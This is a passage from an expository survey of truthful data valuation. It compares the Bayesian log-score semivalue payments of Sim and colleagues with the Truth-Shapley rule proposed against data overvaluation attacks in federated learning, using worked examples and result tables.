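| 250 redundant points | 0.135 | 0.147 | 0.042 |

A rule that pays for each dataset's score on its own gives the redundant provider slightly more, even though the buyer gains more from the unique one. Sim and colleagues call a payment fair only if one provider earns more than another whenever its data adds more to some coalition and no less to any other coalition. The Shapley value meets this condition, as does every semivalue that gives positive weight to every coalition size.

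Fair payments are not always truthful. Under Shapley payments based on accuracy, hospital A could shift $3,000 of hospital C's payment to itself by deleting some of its own records.

### Semivalues of a hidden log score

Sim and colleagues combine the two approaches by keeping the semivalue and changing the utility function. The score of a coalition S is

V(S) = log p(T | data of S) − log p(T)

where T is a validation set that the providers never see. This is the logarithm of the pointwise mutual information of the coalition's data and T, calculated with a Bayesian model.

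As with any semivalue, honesty is the best choice if the true data gives every coalition that contains the provider its highest expected score. To check this, take any coalition that includes hospital A, and let p be the model's prediction of T when everyone is honest. If A submits something else, the prediction changes to q, and A expects the coalition's score to fall by

Σ p × log(p / q)

summed over the possible validation sets. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. A lie that changes the model's predictions therefore costs A something in every coalition, and the semivalue adds up these losses.

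In the coin example, suppose the buyer keeps one flip of its own as T and pays Alice and Bob their Shapley values. Alice saw heads, and Bob reports honestly.

| Alice's report | Alice's average payment |
|---|---|
| Heads | 0.050 |
| Heads, twice | 0.029 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Tails | −0.162 |

A provider earns the most by reporting honestly. Alice would earn 0.066 if the buyer scored her report alone, but she earns only 0.050 here because the buyer gets some of the same information from Bob's flip.

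The proof relies on three assumptions:

- All providers accept the same Bayesian model and prior, although each may describe its own data differently, for example by declaring noisier measurements.
- They believe that the validation set comes from that model.
- Each believes that the others' data comes from the model too, which in practice means that the others are honest.

Honesty is thus an equilibrium, as in peer prediction, but here the providers can't earn more as a group by agreeing on a lie. Shapley payments add up to the score of the pooled data, and the expected score is highest when the data is honest.

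Choosing a semivalue involves a trade-off between fairness and protection from other providers' lies. If all the weight is on the empty coalition, each provider earns the score of its own data, and honesty is its best strategy whatever the others submit, but payments no longer account for overlap between providers' data. Moving weight to larger coalitions makes payments fairer but exposes them to errors in other providers' data. In tests with a Bayesian neural network, Sim and colleagues found that payments under Beta Shapley (16, 1), which favours small coalitions, depended less on what other providers submitted than Shapley payments did.

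The guarantee also holds for sampled estimates if they are unbiased, so it doesn't cover Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, which is biased. A related guarantee applies when a buyer uses the values only to choose providers. Lying can't narrow the expected gap between a provider and a higher-valued rival, because it lowers the liar's expected value by at least as much as it lowers anyone else's.

### Testing honesty against five lies

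Sim and colleagues tested the rule with four Bayesian models on synthetic data, heart disease records, power plant measurements and images of blood cells. The first provider was either honest or told one of five lies, while the others stayed honest. Most tests had three providers, but the paper gives exact figures for two larger ones, and the table shows the first provider's average Shapley value in each.

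| First provider's strategy | 20 providers, synthetic regression | 6 providers, blood cells |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0161 | 1.160 |
| Submits half its data | 0.0110 | 1.116 |
| Falsifies some outputs or labels | 0.0114 | 1.122 |
| Submits three copies of everything | 0.0161 | 1.167 |
| Adds invented records | −0.0058 | 1.140 |
| Adds noise to the features | 0.0062 | 1.153 |

Honesty earned more than every lie except copying. With 20 providers, copying made no difference on average. On the blood cells it earned slightly more than honesty, 1.167 against 1.160, although the paper describes honesty as the most profitable strategy in both tests. The gain is smaller than the variation between runs, but it also appeared in the three-provider blood-cell tests. Sim and colleagues explain that the prior was too vague, so counting the data three times improved the model's predictions by making them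 more confident. A provider who notices that the buyer's prior is vague can gain by copying without knowing the validation set.

Small violations of the assumptions did not change the result, but larger ones made other lies profitable. With enough noise added to the validation outputs, a provider could earn more by submitting half its data or falsifying some of it than by being honest. These lies left the model less certain, and a less certain model fits noisy outputs better. When a second provider's data contained many errors, the first could gain by submitting copies of its own data to outweigh them.

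The tests don't show whether the rule values data better than earlier methods. Sim and colleagues compare it in detail only with scoring each dataset alone, and they don't claim it outperforms valuations based on accuracy or gradient similarity.

### A fixed budget and a missing validation set

The log score has no fixed range, so the payments may exceed what the buyer can afford. The buyer can divide every payment by a constant, but must choose the constant before seeing the data. If it divides by the largest provider's value instead, a submission can change the divisor as well as the provider's own value. Sim and colleagues can then show only that honesty maximizes the ratio of the provider's expected value to the expected divisor, which is not the same as the expected payment. Sharing a fixed $36,000 in proportion to the values raises the same difficulty, because the total of the values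 also depends on what each provider submits.

Capping payments keeps honesty among the best choices but can remove the penalty for lying. In the three-provider synthetic test with a cap of 0.06, the first provider received the same payment whether it was honest or submitted three copies.

If the buyer has no validation set, it can hold back part of each provider's data, say a quarter, and train on the rest. Each held-back part serves as the validation set for a separate Shapley calculation. A provider's payment is the sum of its values over all these calculations except the one that uses its own held-back records. If that one counted, a provider could raise its payment by submitting data that was easy to predict from itself. In the tests, a provider did this by adding invented records that only its own data predicted well.

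Leaving a provider's own records out of its validation set makes payments somewhat less fair, because two equally useful providers face slightly different validation sets and may earn different amounts. A provider that lies can also hurt the others, since its held-back records are part of their validation sets. When one provider added invented records, the other providers' payments fell, whereas with a separate validation set they usually rose. With half of the data held back, copying became profitable on the synthetic data, perhaps because it made up for the missing half, so Sim and colleagues recommend small validation sets.

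### Lying only while the server measures

Sim and colleagues' rule needs a trusted mediator who holds all the data. In federated learning, the providers, usually called clients, train on their own records and a central server combines the results. To compute Shapley values, the server must repeat this training for many coalitions, and each run needs the clients' cooperation. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a client can train the real model honestly and then lie in the extra runs used only to measure contributions.

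The lie works when the server values parts of a client's data, called blocks, separately. Suppose hospital A holds two blocks, A₁ and A₂, and hospital B holds one. All three are equally good, and a model scores 18 points when trained on one block, 24 on two and 30 on all three. Each block has a Shapley value of 10, so A gets 20 and B gets 10. Collecting the terms for each coalition gives A's value as a weighted sum of scores:

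φ(A) = 2/3 V(A₁A₂B) + 1/3 V(A₁A₂) + 1/6 V(A₁) + 1/6 V(A₂) − 1/6 V(A₁B) − 1/6 V(A₂B) − 1/3 V(B)

The coalition A₁B has a negative weight because its score is used twice. It adds to A₁'s value with weight 1/6, but it is also the baseline for measuring what A₂ adds when it joins last, with weight −1/3. Hospital A owns both blocks, so the weights sum to −1/6, and the hospital gains 1/6 of a point for every point by which the model trained on A₁ and B gets worse.

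| Extra training runs | Weight for A | Honest score | What A does instead | New score | A's gain from both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ alone, A₂ alone | 1/6 each | 18 | Trains on both its blocks | 24 | 2 |
| A₁ with B, A₂ with B | −1/6 each | 24 | Trains on spoiled records | 12 | 4 |

A's value rises from 20 to 26 and B's falls from 10 to 4. The final model is as good as before, because the server had already trained it. The server can't easily detect the lie, since it never sees the records.

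Zheng and colleagues prove that any linear value, meaning one that satisfies additivity and scales with the utility, is a weighted sum of this kind. The attack therefore also threatens leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values. In the example, the leave-one-out values of A's two blocks add up to 12. Spoiling the runs with B raises the total to 36, while B's leave-one-out value stays at 6 because it depends only on the full model and the model trained on A's two blocks.

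They tested the attack on seven tasks, including predicting apartment rents, recognising images and sorting news articles. Each task had 8,000 training examples, split into 9 to 11 blocks that were distributed among three clients. They used three federated learning algorithms, in which clients sent the server either a locally trained model, numerical representations of their records or predictions on a shared dataset. The attacker generally trained on its whole dataset to raise a score and flipped the features of its records to lower one.

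The table shows average results. The changes in value are symmetric percentage changes, which are calculated by dividing the change by the average of the old and new sizes, so they never exceed 200%. On this scale, +77% means a value grew to about 2.25 times its original size. The last column shows how much worse the model became when the server kept only the blocks with above-average values.

| Valuation rule | Attacker's value | Other clients' total value | Loss of model quality |
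|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | +77% | −90% | 8.3% |
| Leave-one-out | +97% | 0% | 6.4% |
| Beta Shapley (16, 1) | +85% | −35% | 6.2% |
| Banzhaf | +51% | −71% | 5.3% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The damage varied widely between tasks. When the server used Shapley values to select blocks for a classifier of Yahoo questions, the attack made the model 34% to 39% worse.

One defence is to hide which coalition each run is for. The client still has to know which of its own blocks to use, and Zheng and colleagues report that it can attack successfully by acting on the average weight of the coalitions that might be involved. How much hiding helps seems to depend on the payment rule. In the example, a request to train on A₁ could be for A₁ alone or for A₁ with B. Under the Shapley value, their weights are 1/6 and −1/6, which cancel if both are equally likely. Under leave-one-out, the weights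 are 0 and −1, so spoiling the data can only raise the client's payment.

### Truth-Shapley

A rule can prevent the attack by ignoring the runs in which lying pays. Zheng and colleagues prove that a linear value makes honesty a client's best choice if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Coalitions that contain only some of a client's blocks have no weight in that client's value or in the total value of the others.
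- Coalitions that contain all of a client's blocks never have a negative weight in its own value or a positive weight in the others' total.

If the values must also add up to the full model's score, they can depend only on coalitions of whole datasets. Truth-Shapley, Zheng and colleagues' proposed rule, first computes an ordinary Shapley value with the clients as players, then divides each client's value among its blocks with a second Shapley calculation. In the second calculation, the utility of a group of blocks is the value the client would have had by contributing only those blocks.

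In the example, A's value is the average of what it adds alone (24) and what it adds to B (30 − 18 = 12). A therefore gets 18, and B gets the remaining 12. A can still lie in the runs that divide its 18 points between its blocks, but it can't change that total.

The first stage is the same calculation that Ghorbani and Zou used for 22 health centres, so a server that only pays clients as a whole doesn't need a new rule. The second stage is useful for choosing blocks, and it requires far fewer runs than valuing every block separately. In one task, predicting the response to a bank's marketing, the clients had 4, 3 and 4 blocks, so Truth-Shapley needs the scores of 144 coalitions, compared with 2,048 for the ordinary Shapley value.

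Truth-Shapley is the only rule that satisfies efficiency and additivity, treats clients symmetrically, treats blocks within a client symmetrically, and credits a client or block that doesn't interact with the others with exactly its own score. But equally good blocks can earn different amounts if they belong to different clients. In the example, all three blocks are equally good, yet each of A's two blocks earns 9 while B's one block earns 12. This happens because the rule pays whole clients, and when data has diminishing returns, a client with more data gets less credit per block.

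The zeros in the results table are expected, because under Truth-Shapley the tested attack is the same as honest behavior. A client using it doesn't interfere with runs that have no weight, and trains on its whole dataset in the rest, as an honest client would. The experiment therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't test any other lie.

Truth-Shapley is also sometimes worse than the Shapley value at choosing data when everyone is honest. Models trained on blocks with above-average values scored 66.1 on average with Truth-Shapley and 67.5 with the Shapley value. In one test on handwritten digits, Truth-Shapley scored 67.7 and the Shapley value 77.9. With the other two ways of choosing blocks, they were about equal on average.

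The guarantee depends on each client believing that its whole, unaltered dataset gives the best score it can achieve. Zheng and colleagues argue that a client who knew of better data would already have used it to train the real model, because that would earn it more. Honesty here therefore means behaving consistently in the real run and the extra runs. A hospital that deletes unusual patients before training starts, or adds invented ones, counts as honest if it does the same throughout. Such lies can pay. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* found that a single client could raise its measured contribution during ordinary federated training without making the model less accurate. Zheng and colleagues also assume that no client wants to damage the model.

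### What each guarantee covers

| | Semivalues of a hidden log score | Truth-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider doesn't know | The validation set and the others' data | Nothing has to be secret, but the client must not know of better data than its own |
| What it must believe about the others | That they are honest | Anything, as long as its own data still looks like its best choice |
| Lies covered | Any change to its records that changes the model's predictions | Training on different data in the extra runs |
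| Who holds the records | A trusted mediator | Each client |
| Models | Bayesian models, including small neural networks | Any model trained by federated learning |

The two results complement each other. Sim and colleagues' rule treats each provider's whole dataset as one player, as Truth-Shapley's first stage does. Zheng and colleagues have to assume that providers expect their true data to score best, and Sim and colleagues' log score gives providers a reason to expect this. Combining the two results for ordinary federated learning would require a proof for non-Bayesian models. Sim and colleagues leave both federated learning and such models to future work.

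Neither guarantee covers a provider with several accounts. Both rules pay each account its exact Shapley value, and Burnat and Davidson proved that no such rule can remove the gain from using several accounts. Under the log score, whether a provider gains depends on how it uses the accounts. If Alice saw one head and reports it from two accounts, her average payment falls from 0.050 to 0.034, because the copy makes the model overconfident. If she saw two heads and reports one from each account, her average payment rises from 0.117 to 0.127.

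Under Truth-Shapley, hospital A can undo the defence by registering each of its blocks as a separate client. Its payment for behaving honestly rises from 18 to 20, and the runs that Truth-Shapley had ignored count again. If A then spoils the runs that include B and uses both blocks when the server asks for one, its payment returns to 26.

Lee and colleagues address splitting with the Faithful Group Shapley Value, which adds up the Shapley values of a provider's individual records. In federated learning, that sum gives weight to coalitions with only part of a client's data, which is what the attack exploits. A server that can't see the records or verify identities therefore has to choose between a rule that rewards splitting and one that rewards lying in the extra runs. A trusted valuator that holds the data and does the retraining itself avoids this conflict.

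Collusion causes the same problem as one provider using several accounts. Suppose A₁ and A₂ are separate hospitals that agree to spoil any run that includes B and only one of them. If both are otherwise honest, the values of A₁, A₂ and B change from 10 each to 12, 12 and 6. Both colluders gain without having to pay each other, although either would have lost by spoiling its runs alone.

Colluding providers have fewer ways to manipulate payments under the log score because each submits a single dataset, which the mediator uses for every coalition. The providers as a whole can't expect to gain by lying, but the proof doesn't rule out two of them gaining at the expense of a third. The proof also assumes that the mediator doesn't leak the validation set or favour anyone.

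Both rules take the cost of supplying data as given, unlike the Myerson and VCG payments that Fan and colleagues adapt.
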